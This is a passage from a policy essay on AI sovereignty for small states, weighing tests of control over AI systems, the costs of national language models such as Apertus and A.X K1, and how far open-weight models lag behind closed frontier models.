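The inspection, modification and rule-making tests put into specific terms what Belli means by understanding, adapting and regulating a system. The exit test covers optionality. The continuity test comes from García-Herrero and Dutta's criticism of definitions that rest on rules alone. Despite its extensive AI law, the European Union could not keep Fable 5 available to Europeans in June. Self-sufficiency needs no separate test, because making something at home matters here only if it helps a state pass these five.

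How thoroughly a state can inspect a model depends on its level of access. Through an API, the tax office can send in 500 old letters and have its lawyers grade the replies. With the weights, it can run the same tests without the provider watching, on a version it knows will not change. With the training data, it can also check where an error came from. All of this takes staff, and Tran (2026) notes in *Who Can Change Course?* that regulators may have strong legal powers but too few qualified people to exercise them.

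A state's ability to modify an AI system includes the power to refuse changes to it. Data & Society's *Rethinking AI Sovereignty in and from the Majority World* describes a clinic whose AI health assistant behaved differently one morning because engineers thousands of miles away had updated the model overnight. The contract allowed the vendor to "update, suspend, or withdraw" it at will. Singh and Sengupta add that a state can lose control even of a model it built, as updates and connections to outside services introduce foreign dependencies. States therefore need to keep testing for autonomy after they buy a system.

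Leaving a provider often costs more than it first appears. According to Tran, a government leaving a cloud provider may have to rewrite its applications for a different API, transfer large datasets, replace its identity and monitoring services, rebuild its fine-tuned models and retrain its staff. A test of whether exit is "bearable" needs a cost limit and a deadline. The tax office might pass, for example, if it can move to another supplier within three months for less than one year's fees. The test also needs limits for continuity, such as how many hours of interruption the office can accept and how much worse the substitute may be.

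Adding the results into one score would be a mistake because, as Tran warns, a single sovereignty score hides differences between the things people want from sovereignty. A system that passes inspection perfectly but fails continuity will still stop working when its supplier withdraws.

### Three imaginary states

Suppose one small state has trained its own model but runs it on a foreign cloud. Another has strict AI laws, but its government offices use only foreign APIs. A third has downloaded a good open-weight model but owns no accelerators.

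| Test | Own model, foreign cloud | Strict laws, foreign APIs | Stored weights, no chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Fails, unless a copy can run elsewhere | Fails | Fails |
| Inspection | Passes | Partial, from outside | Very limited |
| Modification | Passes while it can rent computing | Partial, on the provider's terms | Fails |
| Rule-making | Strong over the model, weak over the cloud | Strong over users, weak over providers | No running system to govern |
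| Exit | Possible but laborious | Easy between providers, hard between producer states | No service to leave |

A state that has built its own model has done the most expensive part, but if the model runs on an American cloud, the state can still lose the service in an afternoon. Microsoft and Amazon have promised European customers that they will go to court to fight any order to suspend their services. Meinhardt and colleagues take such promises as an admission that American law still applies to these clouds. If the only copy of the weights is in the cloud, the state loses its model along with the service. A second copy at home fits on an ordinary disk and costs almost nothing. With that copy, the state can restore the service on other computers, though this may take a long time if they are scarce. The next version of the model is also at risk, because the state needs rented accelerators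 to train it.

Rule-making is more complicated for the state with strict laws. It can forbid its tax office to let a model decide penalties, and it can enforce that rule because the office and its officials are in the country. It can also order a foreign provider to disclose how it tested its model. But if the provider has no staff or assets in the country, the state can only impose fines it may never collect or a ban that would hurt its own users. Buying a package made for governments may not help either. Meinhardt and colleagues found that OpenAI's offers adapt its products to local languages and needs but do not let customers inspect or modify the underlying systems. This state does best on exit, because its offices can probably move to a different provider within weeks, although one order from Washington could cover every American provider.

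The state with stored weights does worst in the table but may be the cheapest to help. If its model is the size of A.X K1, one copy needs four H200 accelerators, which cost about 120,000 dollars at the price assumed earlier, plus a server to hold them and people who can run it. Alternatively, the state could rent computing power in a third country. Until it does one or the other, it can't test the model properly or fine-tune it, and its officials have nothing to use. The weights are half of a fallback, a system that takes over when a foreign service stops. The state with strict laws lacks such weights, so the two policies would work much better together.

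### A planner's model of sovereignty and openness

The tests show where a state is weak but not how to divide its money. Singh and Sengupta, who work for the consultancy Accenture and wrote the paper in a personal capacity, treat that as a planning problem. A government spends a fixed budget on four "pillars": data (D), computing (C), control over models (M) and norms (N), meaning how well AI reflects local languages, values and priorities. Spending raises each pillar from 0 towards 1, with diminishing returns. For data, the formula is

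$$D = 1 - e^{-ax}$$

where x is the amount spent and a measures how much capacity each unit of money buys. Computing and norms follow the same formula. Control over models has an extra term, because a state can hardly control a model without data and computing:

$$M = 1 - e^{-ax} + \theta\, D\, C$$

A higher θ means that data and computing reinforce each other more. M cannot exceed 1. The sovereignty index, S, is a weighted average of the four pillars.

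The government also chooses its openness, O, from 0 (no foreign technology or cooperation) to 1 (fully networked). Openness brings benefits that level off and an exposure cost that rises in a straight line. The government maximises

$$W = \alpha S + (1-\alpha)\, g \ln(1+kO) - \lambda p\, O$$

Here α is the weight on sovereignty, g and k set the size and shape of the benefits, p is the cost of exposure and λ is the government's sensitivity to that risk. The solution consists of two rules. The government should spend until the last dollar adds equally to S in every pillar. It should open up until a little more openness brings as much cost as benefit, which happens at

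$$O^{*} = \frac{(1-\alpha)\,g}{\lambda p} - \frac{1}{k}$$

with results below 0 counting as 0 and results above 1 as 1.

Suppose a small state has 10 million dollars and the four pillars have equal weights, with a = 0.2 per million dollars and θ = 0.5. If the government spends everything on a national model, M reaches 0.86 but the other pillars stay at zero, so S is only 0.22. An even split raises S to 0.413. The best split, about 3 million each for data and computing and 2 million each for models and norms, gives 0.416. Optimizing the split therefore barely improves on an even one, but putting all the money into a model roughly halves S.

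As an example with invented inputs, let α = 0.6, g = 1, k = 4 and λp = 0.5. The best level of openness is then 0.4/0.5 − 0.25, or 0.55. If a cutoff abroad makes the government twice as worried about exposure, λp rises to 1 and the best level falls to 0.15. Singh and Sengupta apply the model to India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, none of which is a small state. They do so mostly in words and don't estimate the model's main parameters.

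A larger problem than the missing data is that the formula for O* omits spending, so in the model a government that builds a fallback is exactly as exposed as before. In reality, the main reason to build a fallback is to reduce the damage from a cutoff, and a state that has one can accept more openness.

The smooth spending curves are also wrong for small budgets, which small states often have. On these curves, the first dollar always buys the most, but a state that buys only three of the four accelerators it needs to load an AI model can't use them to run that model.

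The index also lets strength in one pillar make up for a complete lack of another. In the example, a state with near-perfect data and norms but no computing and no model would score almost 0.5, more than the best plan achieves, even though it would have no AI to run. The model doesn't include a foreign government that reacts, and its exposure cost rises steadily with openness, whoever is in power abroad. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a qualitative model of competition between states, includes a strategic adversary. Singh and Sengupta's model is a useful argument against spending everything on one pillar, but a poor guide to how open a particular small state should be.

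### When there is nothing to switch to

In *The real test of AI governance isn't in Brussels*, Mohamed Shareef objects that optionality assumes a state has options. He was chief information officer at the Maldives' national IT centre and later minister of state responsible for technology. He writes that a small island state that wants a digital identity system may find only two credible vendors. The contract is too small to matter to a global supplier, so the state can't bargain. Its data are already in a foreign cloud, and moving them would break a service the population depends on. Such a state keeps the legal right to govern but loses the practical capacity to do so.

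Shareef argues that three goals conflict in every major AI deployment, and that no state can achieve them all: citizens' ability to contest automated decisions, the state's freedom from capture by a vendor, and its technical ability to audit and modify the system. His example is a tender for a biometric identity system that serves everyone, creates no capacity for surveillance, permits a full audit and costs less than half a million dollars, which no vendor could deliver. This is good evidence that the Maldives can't afford all three, but it doesn't prove that a richer country couldn't achieve them.

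The objection is strongest for systems that a supplier builds specially for one government, such as an identity register. It is weaker for general-purpose models, because several providers compete for customers and the island's tax office can buy the same API access as a large company, often at the same published price. The office may still find that few models write its language well. Sometimes a government has no real choice. Shareef describes a minister whose country will have no early warning of cyclones unless it buys a closed prediction model from a company abroad. That model would fail the tests for inspection and modification, but the minister should buy it anyway, since a government may have good reason to accept the risk that a failed test identifies.

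García-Herrero and Dutta have the best reply. They argue that a state needs only enough capacity of its own, shared with others, to move its critical work and keep operating during a disruption, rather than a market full of suppliers. They compare this capacity to a spare wheel. The state still depends on its supplier, but it can reverse that dependence and negotiate a return to the supplier without an emergency at home. The Maldives, for example, might keep a current copy of its identity register on a server it runs jointly with other island states, with software that does little more than confirm a citizen's identity. The service would be worse, but it would keep running if the vendor left.

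The reply shows that states can create an option where the market offers none, but not that the smallest states can do so. García-Herrero and Dutta's evidence covers seven large economies, from the United States to Taiwan, and they do not say what would stop a member from keeping its computing to itself once it had enough. Shareef's proposal is also regional, with shared technical bodies and joint bargaining through groups such as the Caribbean Community and the Pacific Islands Forum. He does not expect any small island country to be able to audit a frontier model by itself.

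## National language models

A backup for foreign AI can take several forms. The best known is a national model, which a government pays for or sponsors to have one under domestic control. National models are one kind of sovereign AI project. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), the August update to its index, found only one such project in January 2023, but 184 across 67 countries by the middle of 2026. Of the 184, 32 percent were model projects. Two-fifths of the countries had only one project of any kind.

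CNAS reports that the United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of disclosed government investment in AI, and that outside the ten largest spenders a country's total is rarely more than a few hundred million dollars. These totals include data centres, so the amount spent on models is smaller still. What a government gets for its money depends largely on how much of the training its own developers do.

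### Three products with one label

Developers who train a model from scratch start with random weights and choose the training text, the model's size and its vocabulary of tokens. A vocabulary designed for English splits Korean or Estonian words into many fragments, so the model needs more steps to read and write the same text. A.X K1, a mainly Korean model, has a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens.

In continued training, developers take the weights of a finished foreign model and train them further on billions of tokens of new text, usually in the national language. The model learns words and facts it lacked but keeps most of what it learned before, including mistakes that the new owner can't trace without the original training data.

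Light fine-tuning uses thousands of worked examples, such as the tax office's 20,000 letters and approved replies. It changes the way a model answers much more than the information it contains.

The three differ greatly in price. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the cost of training in dollars by dividing the number of calculations by the speed an accelerator achieves in practice, then multiplying the hours by an hourly rent. It assumes an Nvidia H800 chip with a peak of 989 trillion calculations a second, of which training uses 15 to 35 percent, and a rent of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per weight per token. The results below are for a model with 70 billion weights, trained at 25 percent of peak speed.

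| Method | Tokens processed | GPU-hours | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fine-tuning | 120 million | 57 | $85–170 |
| Continued training | 100 billion | 47,000 | $71,000–142,000 |
| From scratch | 10 trillion | 4.7 million | $7–14 million |

The first row represents roughly three passes through the tax office's letters. Having lawyers check the examples would cost far more than the chips.

If the base is an open-weight model, all three methods leave the government with the weights, so they do equally well on continuity and modification. They differ on inspection, because only a state that trained from scratch, or used a base with published data, has the training data. They also differ on licensing. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by a co-author of the CNAS index writing as consensusdrift, found that projects with a foreign base generally release their models under that base's licence.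 These projects also depend on a foreign developer to release a new base whenever they want a much better model.

About 40 percent of the model projects in the August data train from scratch, which CNAS attributes to governments' fear of losing foreign suppliers. The index page, however, shows 21 such projects, closer to a third of the total. Llama is still the most common foreign base, but six countries now use Chinese models, which almost no national project used before 2025.

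### What the frontier costs

None of these projects is close to the frontier, and the cost of reaching it rises every year. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the cost of training the largest models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. The current figure in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, is 3.5. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates in the hundreds of millions of dollars for training a 2026 frontier-class model. If one costs 500 million dollars now and the cost keeps growing by a factor of 3.5 a year, a frontier model would cost 1.75 billion in 2027 and about 6 billion in 2028.

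A developer also needs a computing cluster for training. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would cost $3 billion to $5 billion and need 130 to 180 megawatts of power. Part of that estimate comes from a consultancy, but the cost is consistent with the $34,000 release price of Nvidia's H100 given in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. At that price, the chips alone would cost $3.4 billion. A $4 billion cluster would cost about $440 per resident in Switzerland and about $3,100 per resident in Estonia.

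Owning a data centre would also be expensive. Epoch AI estimates the yearly cost of a large American data centre at 8.5 million dollars per megawatt, including the purchase price spread over the life of the equipment. At that rate, a 150-megawatt site would cost about 1.3 billion dollars a year. The chips also become obsolete for training frontier models, with a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it.

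A cluster of 100,000 chips is no longer large. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

The final training run accounts for only a fraction of the cost of developing a model. Before it, developers test ideas on smaller models, generate training data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final runs with total spending on research computing at three companies. The share was 9.6 percent at OpenAI, 12.3 percent at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6 percent at its rival MiniMax. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with the idea that followers need fewer experiments because they can copy what worked for the leaders, but Z.ai's share is close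 to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle the question. A government that budgets only for the final run would probably need four to ten times as much computing as it planned for.

Building a national language model also takes skilled researchers. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Hiring a hundred at that salary would cost $35 million a year, several times the cost of renting the computers to train a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch. Universities pay less, but their best graduates can take jobs at these companies instead.

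### Last year's model at a discount

Any fixed level of AI ability gets cheaper to reach over time, even as the frontier gets more expensive. One reason is that better training methods and data reduce the computing needed. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a tenfold reduction each year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to 50-fold. Chip performance per dollar also improves by 49 percent a year. Together, these gains make the same ability about 15 times cheaper after a year by the best guess, and three times cheaper at the low end of the interval.

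A simple calculation shows how far behind a small budget leaves a country. Let C be the cost of training today's frontier model and B the state's budget. The frontier's cost grows by a factor g each year, and the cost of a fixed ability falls by a factor d. The frontier model of L years ago then cost C/g^L, and matching it today costs C/(gd)^L. The state can afford to match it when that equals B, which gives

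$$L = \frac{\ln(C/B)}{\ln(gd)}$$

With C at $500 million, B at $10 million and g at 3.5, the lag is about one year if d is 15 and 1.7 years if d is 3. Doubling the budget shortens the lag by only two to four months, because the lag depends on the logarithm of the budget. If the budget stays fixed while frontier costs keep growing, the lag lengthens by four to six months every year.

These lags are probably too short, because the formula covers only the final training run, not the experiments or the staff. Epoch AI also warns that some of the measured savings come from methods that help large training runs more than small ones, so a country with a small cluster may benefit less. Other savings come from distillation, which means training on the outputs of stronger models and may cut the computing a follower needs several times over. A national project that relies on distillation depends on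 access to the models it was meant to replace. If American companies keep their best models to themselves, distillation will become less effective.

The price buyers pay per token for a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. A national model therefore competes with foreign services that keep getting cheaper as well as better.

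### South Korea's A.X K1

The Korean government treats independence from foreign base models as a goal in itself. A.X K1, the 519-billion-parameter model described earlier, came out of a programme to train models from scratch. South Korea is a middle power with a large electronics industry, so its costs give small states an idea of what a serious attempt at independence requires.

The government has not disclosed the budget, but the published details allow an estimate. The main phase lasted about 73 days, or 1,752 hours. The cluster grew from 1,024 to 1,536 accelerators during training, so the phase used between 1.8 and 2.7 million GPU-hours. At Denain and Wu's rental prices, that would cost between 2.7 and 8.1 million dollars. Their prices are for H800s, and the newer H200s that SK Telecom used may cost more to rent.

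If that main phase made up the same share of research computing as final runs did at the three companies above, the full computing bill would be between $12 million and $84 million. SK Telecom bought its accelerators instead of renting them. At the $30,000 each assumed earlier, 1,536 of them would cost $46 million, though the company can reuse them.

For that money, it got a model well below the frontier. Its training took an estimated 2 × 10^24 calculations, assuming six per token for each of the 33 billion weights in use at a time. Epoch AI estimates twice as many for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, and guesses about 20 times as many for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. A wealthy small state could afford a run of this size. Estonia's 13 million dollars, at ten dollars a head, might pay for the final run but not for many failed attempts before it.

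### Apertus and the translators of Ticino

Switzerland is the clearest case of a small state that has trained a large model from scratch. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 and 70 billion weights. They published the training data and code along with the weights, so anyone can follow the training step by step, and the licence permits commercial use.

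The project relied on resources that most small states lack. *Compliant by design*, by the Swiss academy of engineering sciences (SATW), mentions more than 100 scientists, several months on more than 4,000 Nvidia chips and an electricity bill above a million Swiss francs. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) lists a core team of 17. If "several months" means three, the training took at least 8.6 million GPU-hours, which would cost 13 to 26 million dollars at the rental rates used above. SATW adds that Switzerland was lucky to have bought its chips before the United States restricted their export.

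Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Ticino company that builds products on Apertus, told Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that the model was already around two years behind the best American models at launch. The formula above would predict a shorter lag for the money spent. One likely reason for the difference is that the developers used only public data whose owners had not objected. In the team's own benchmarks, the original 70-billion-parameter version scored well below open-weight models of similar size, especially in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Version 1.5, released in July 2026, added images and audio and improved the model's reasoning. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* that it is not meant to compete with private companies' frontier models.

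The canton of Ticino uses Apertus for translation. Its administration works in Italian and translates documents into and out of German, French, Romanian, Ukrainian and other languages. Many of these documents contain personal details, so staff sometimes have to remove names by hand before using the online translator DeepL. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* describes how Artificialy fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus on translations, ending with human examples and feedback. The canton runs the model in its own data centre and planned to begin with about 100 employees.

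In Artificialy's tests, the small Apertus model scored 90 percent before it was fine-tuned for translation and 94 percent afterwards, while Meta's Llama Scout scored 91.4 percent. Artificialy, the supplier, ran these tests itself and, as far as the published results show, did not fine-tune Llama Scout. The tests are good evidence that a small, specialised model can do this job, but they don't show that the model has to be Swiss.

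Ticino's earlier tool used Mixtral, an open-weight model that, like Apertus, would have kept running if its maker had withdrawn. Switching to Apertus therefore did not improve continuity, but it gave the canton a model with published training data, which does better on the inspection test. Rudi Belotti, the canton's head of systems, said the lawful origin of the data was an important reason for the switch.

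### Models on other countries' foundations

Singapore takes a more flexible approach. AI Singapore, the national programme behind the SEA-LION models, has adapted several foreign base models, including Apertus and Alibaba's Qwen. According to consensusdrift, SEA-LION was the only national project in the index with a Qwen base before 2025. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore says the team chose Apertus because researchers sometimes need to know exactly what data went into a model, but concedes that full openness rules out some data and so lowers performance.

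The move to Qwen makes little difference to continuity, because Singapore can keep running the versions it has. But future versions depend partly on Alibaba, a Chinese company that consensusdrift reports has signalled a more closed approach. Singapore protects itself by working with several base models. If Alibaba stopped releasing weights, the team could apply its regional texts and tests to another developer's model. Bulgaria's BgGPT and Denmark's foundation models follow a similar approach, but each project uses a single base, from Mistral. At the rents in the table above, a modest research grant could cover the main computing costs of such a project.

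Kazakhstan is in a weaker position with AlemLLM. The Chinese company 01.AI gave the model's developers direct technical support, and CNAS says the base model is reportedly proprietary and Chinese. If so, Kazakhstan can't download the next version from a public website, and outsiders can't check what the national developers added. If it holds the weights, Kazakhstan could still run the model through a dispute with China, but improving it afterwards would be much harder.

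The United Arab Emirates has far more money than any of these countries, so it would be among the first to stop buying from foreign frontier providers if a national model could replace them. It has reportedly spent 148 billion dollars on AI at home and abroad since the start of 2024, and its open-weight models include the Falcon family. Yet Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, observes that it still depends on foreign chips and frontier models, which it secures through negotiated access and security agreements with the United States. Even with Falcon available, an Emirati university and the technology group G42 built their reasoning model K2 Think, released in September 2025, on the foreign model Qwen.

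### Does the argument for building hold?

The usual argument for a national model is that a state may lose access to foreign models, so it should have its own. The argument holds only if nobody abroad can switch the national model off, it is good enough, its funding continues, and people use it.

A foreign government can't take away a national model's weights if a copy is stored on computers in the country, but the system around them depends more on foreign companies. CNAS found that more than three-fifths of sovereign AI projects disclose a foreign partner, and that four-fifths of those projects involve an American company. A.X K1 and Apertus both needed Nvidia chips, so the US government could delay their successors by restricting chip exports, even if it couldn't stop the current versions.

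More importantly, the premise is equally true of any open-weight model that a state has already downloaded, so it supports keeping weights at home, not training a model. Training a model protects a state if foreign developers stop releasing weights, which is a real risk. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, said its Muse Spark model was "not suitable for open sourcing" in its current form. This matters to the many projects that started from Meta's Llama, though Epoch AI reports that Meta plans to offer open versions eventually.

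If all such releases stopped tomorrow, states would keep the models they had already downloaded, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. Under the assumptions above, a project with $10 million per training run would need 1.5 to 3.5 years to match a model that costs $500 million to train today. Until then, those models would be the better fallback. After that, a national team would start to be useful, provided it had kept up its skills.

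About two-thirds of the from-scratch models in the index have fewer than 70 billion weights, a fortieth of Kimi K3's. Whether a national model is good enough depends on the task. The evidence from Ticino is encouraging for translating a residence permit, but answering citizens' questions is harder. Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, has run Apertus in its assistant for city services since September 2025, as its *Apertus after 8 months* describes. A year on, the agency told Swissinfo that version 1.5 gave more useful answers but still lagged behind commercial models in keeping to its sources, and that it had not used Apertus in any client project. Artificialy, which likes the model, says Apertus also lags behind other open-weight models at tasks with several steps. A model like Apertus cannot replace frontier models in cyber defence, where even the best open-weight models trail them badly.

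Governments are most likely to overlook the third premise, continued funding, because a launch looks like the end of a project. Without regular retraining, a model's information about laws, prices and ministers goes out of date. In an interview with ti&m, a Swiss software company, the Apertus team said it planned two releases a year. Each release needs computing time that other scientists also want, and the project's community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, acknowledges a debate about how much Apertus should get. By the formula above, the model would also fall further behind every year on a flat budget.

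Australia's Matilda, a privately led attempt at a national model, had a similar problem. BCG, a consultancy, reports that Matilda's backers now accept that they need foreign hardware, software and training text to keep it competitive. It concludes that "You can nationalize the artifact, but not the capability" without everything else that keeps models improving. BCG sells advice to governments choosing among these options, but the Swiss experience supports its conclusion.

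The hardest premise to assess is that people will use a national model. People have downloaded Apertus more than four million times, but downloads are a poor measure of how many people rely on a model. Lavrovsky knows of at least 70 deployments and more than 100 derived versions, including SEA-LION's. A government can tell its own offices what to use, as Ticino is doing for confidential documents, but it can't make citizens give up a better assistant on their phones. Officials who find the national model frustrating may also paste letters into a foreign one despite their instructions.

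A finished application can also fail for reasons unrelated to the model. Liip's assistant gave a wrong figure for Zurich's population partly because a search component had picked an outdated source. A state that spends its whole budget on training will have nothing left for such components, even though its officials will judge the model by the answers they get.

For a general-purpose assistant, the argument's second and fourth premises do not hold in most small states, and the third does not hold in many. The argument is stronger for a narrow task with confidential data, where an existing open-weight model is often enough. A few wealthy states may still have good reason to train from scratch. SATW stresses that Apertus gave students a rare chance to work on a modern model. People who learn this way can later test, adapt and repair foreign systems too. A ministry could reasonably fund such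 a model as education and research, without expecting it to match ChatGPT.

### Languages with few speakers

The case for a national project is much stronger when a language has too few speakers to attract commercial developers. Companies have little reason to improve a model's Romansh, which would help one small Alpine community, when improving its English would help hundreds of millions of customers. About 40 percent of the training data for Switzerland's Apertus model is in languages other than English, compared with an estimated 10 percent for current models generally. Herzog (2025), in *Switzerland offers the world a Romansh-speaking AI model*, reports that Apertus's 1,800 languages include Romansh and Swiss German, though critics have pointed to the model's many mistakes.

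A provider whose models never handle a language well gives its speakers a poor service, even if export controls never threaten their access. Poor language support also affects policy autonomy, because a government can't offer equal services in all its official languages if the only available models are good at one of them. India's government-backed Sarvam is designed to support 22 national languages, and Joshi describes rural patients using it to get medical advice and make appointments through WhatsApp. A slightly better English model wouldn't give those patients the same benefit.

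A national language model does not always have to be trained from scratch. Greece's Krikri is built on Llama. Countries can also share the work through regional projects such as Latam-GPT. If an existing model handles related languages, continued training may be enough, at a small fraction of the price. Training from scratch makes more sense when existing tokenizers split the language's words badly, or when its speakers want to know and approve the training texts.

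Any national language model needs good text, such as parliamentary records, school books, broadcasts with transcripts, and translations that people have checked. A country can reuse this collection each time a better base model appears, so it stays useful longer than a model does. The country can also give the collection to foreign developers and let them pay for training. Even an island state with 60,000 people, which could not train a model like Apertus, could pay a few teachers and translators to build a collection that would let someone else's model work in its language. Yet CNAS found that data projects made up only 5 percent of new sovereign AI projects in the first half of 2026.

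## Adopting open-weight models

A state can have its own model without training one. Between late October and early December 2026, Mistral, Moonshot and Amazon each published the weights of a model with at least a trillion parameters. A government that stores a copy pays nothing for the training, and nobody abroad can switch the model off.

### What comes with the download

Amazon released Ergo, its first open-weight model, on 1 December. TrustList's *Ergo*, an entry in a British software directory, lists three download sizes for the model's 1.1 trillion weights, from 626 gigabytes to 2.22 terabytes. The smaller files store each weight less precisely. An island tax office with a gigabit connection could download the smallest in about an hour and a half and keep it on a portable disk.

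Model weights are numbers in a file, and the file does not contact the developer. A model running on a machine without an internet connection can't send a taxpayer's record abroad, whether the model is Chinese or American. The chatbot apps that Chinese companies offer, however, run on the companies' own computers and send them whatever the user types.

The office usually doesn't get the training data, so it could not rebuild the model. It doesn't get the next version either. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and an improved version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in the autumn. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the new model is K3 with much more computing used in the last stage of training, on tasks from hundreds of fields. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the share of false claims on the company's stress test fell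 from 23.4 to 8.3 percent. A state that had stored K3 in July was legally and technically able to try the same thing, but hardly any small state has the training tasks, the staff or the computers.

States also need the hardware to run these models. Ergo's smallest file needs at least five H200 accelerators just to load. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that Amazon optimised the model for its own chips, and that it was unclear how easily others could run it at first. States with less money can choose a smaller model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card, which fits in a good desktop computer, match the frontier of a year earlier or less.

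### Open source and rented copies

Most open-weight models are not open source, though people often call them that. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, published a definition for AI in 2024 that requires the weights, the code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Switzerland's Apertus comes with all of this. Kimi K3, Mistral Large 4 and Ergo have licences written by their makers.

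A licence can exclude whole countries. Meta's terms for Llama 4, released in 2025, withheld the rights to its multimodal models from companies based in the European Union and people living there. An Estonian software firm could download the weights but would have no right to build on them. A licence dispute goes to court, however, and the model keeps running in the meantime, whereas a customer of a closed API can't count on keeping access. The licences of national projects are somewhat less restrictive. Of the 50 projects in the January data that consensusdrift analysed, 26 had permissive licences and 11 published weights with restrictions such as a ban on commercial use.

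A government can also use an open-weight model without storing it. Ergo is available through Amazon's cloud as well as for download, according to *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026). Amazon charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, so the tax official's letter would cost 1.3 cents. Moonshot charges $2 and $10 for K3.1 Pro, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). At those prices the same letter would cost 3 cents, compared with the 15 cents it cost on Fable 5.

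These are good prices, but the letter again goes abroad, and an order to Amazon would stop the service just as Lutnick's letter stopped Fable 5. One advantage over renting a closed model is that if the host withdraws, another can load the identical file, and the office's instructions and tests will still work. If an order covered every American cloud, the service would keep running only if the weights were on machines at home or in a country that would not follow the order.

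### How far behind

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, compared with three months between 2023 and October 2025. It scores models on an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and counted back to the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This test is lenient, because an open-weight model passes if it comes out ahead in 5 percent of resampled scores. If it must have the higher score outright, the lag is six months. The average difference in score is eight points, about the same as the improvement from OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 to its GPT-5.5 of April 2026.

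A newer estimate is more favourable to open weights. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index and measured how long ago a publicly sold closed model had first matched each open one. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, and Ergo was 177. A stored model's lag grows by a day every day, so if a ministry took six months after K3.1 Pro's release to test and install it, the model would be about eight months behind when it came into use.

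Both estimates rely heavily on public benchmarks, which developers can train for. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that covers 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Amazon's launch figures for Ergo show the same pattern. Amazon (2026) tested the leading models on public benchmarks for programming (DeepSWE) and scientific computing (Terminal-Bench Science), and on tasks from its own businesses that it had kept out of training. The numbers are percentages of tasks solved.

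| Model | Programming | Scientific computing | Amazon's private tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | 71.3 | 61.2 | 85.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | 71.2 | 67.9 | 80.8 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 77.9 | 35.7 | 58.6 |
| Ergo | 74.2 | 21.3 | 65.4 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 59.1 | 3.1 | 39.4 |

The best open-weight model is 20 points behind the best closed one on the private tasks, though a government that looked only at the programming test would conclude that the gap had closed. Amazon's choice of tasks may favour Ergo over Kimi, but it can hardly explain why two competitors' closed models did so much better than Ergo. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models than the two in the table. However, Ergo and K3.1 Pro both beat GPT-5.5, which scored 55.3 on the private tasks and was one of the best models on sale in the spring.

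Mistral Large 4 is the strongest model in the table from outside the two producer states, and it also matters to European governments because of how it was built and released. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Mistral trained it from scratch in about two months, on 4,000 Nvidia accelerators in its own European data centres. Mistral then trained it for three more weeks, which improved its programming and cyber defence, and released the weights (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). On Amazon's private tasks, it did slightly worse than Opus 4.8, the model that stayed on sale while Fable 5 was unavailable.

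All these comparisons leave out the American companies' unreleased models. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Epoch AI gives this as a reason why its own figure probably understates the gap. The lag behind the best existing model is therefore probably longer than three to six months, though nobody outside the companies can measure how much longer. The lag behind models on sale matters more to a customer deciding what to buy, but a state worried about what a rival might do needs to consider the lag behind the best model, released or not.

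### Work that does not get harder

The argument for relying on stored weights is that a government doesn't need newer frontier models if an existing open-weight model does the jobs the government has for AI well enough, those jobs won't get harder, and nobody can take the model away. The weakest assumption is that the jobs won't get harder, since some do whenever other people get better models.

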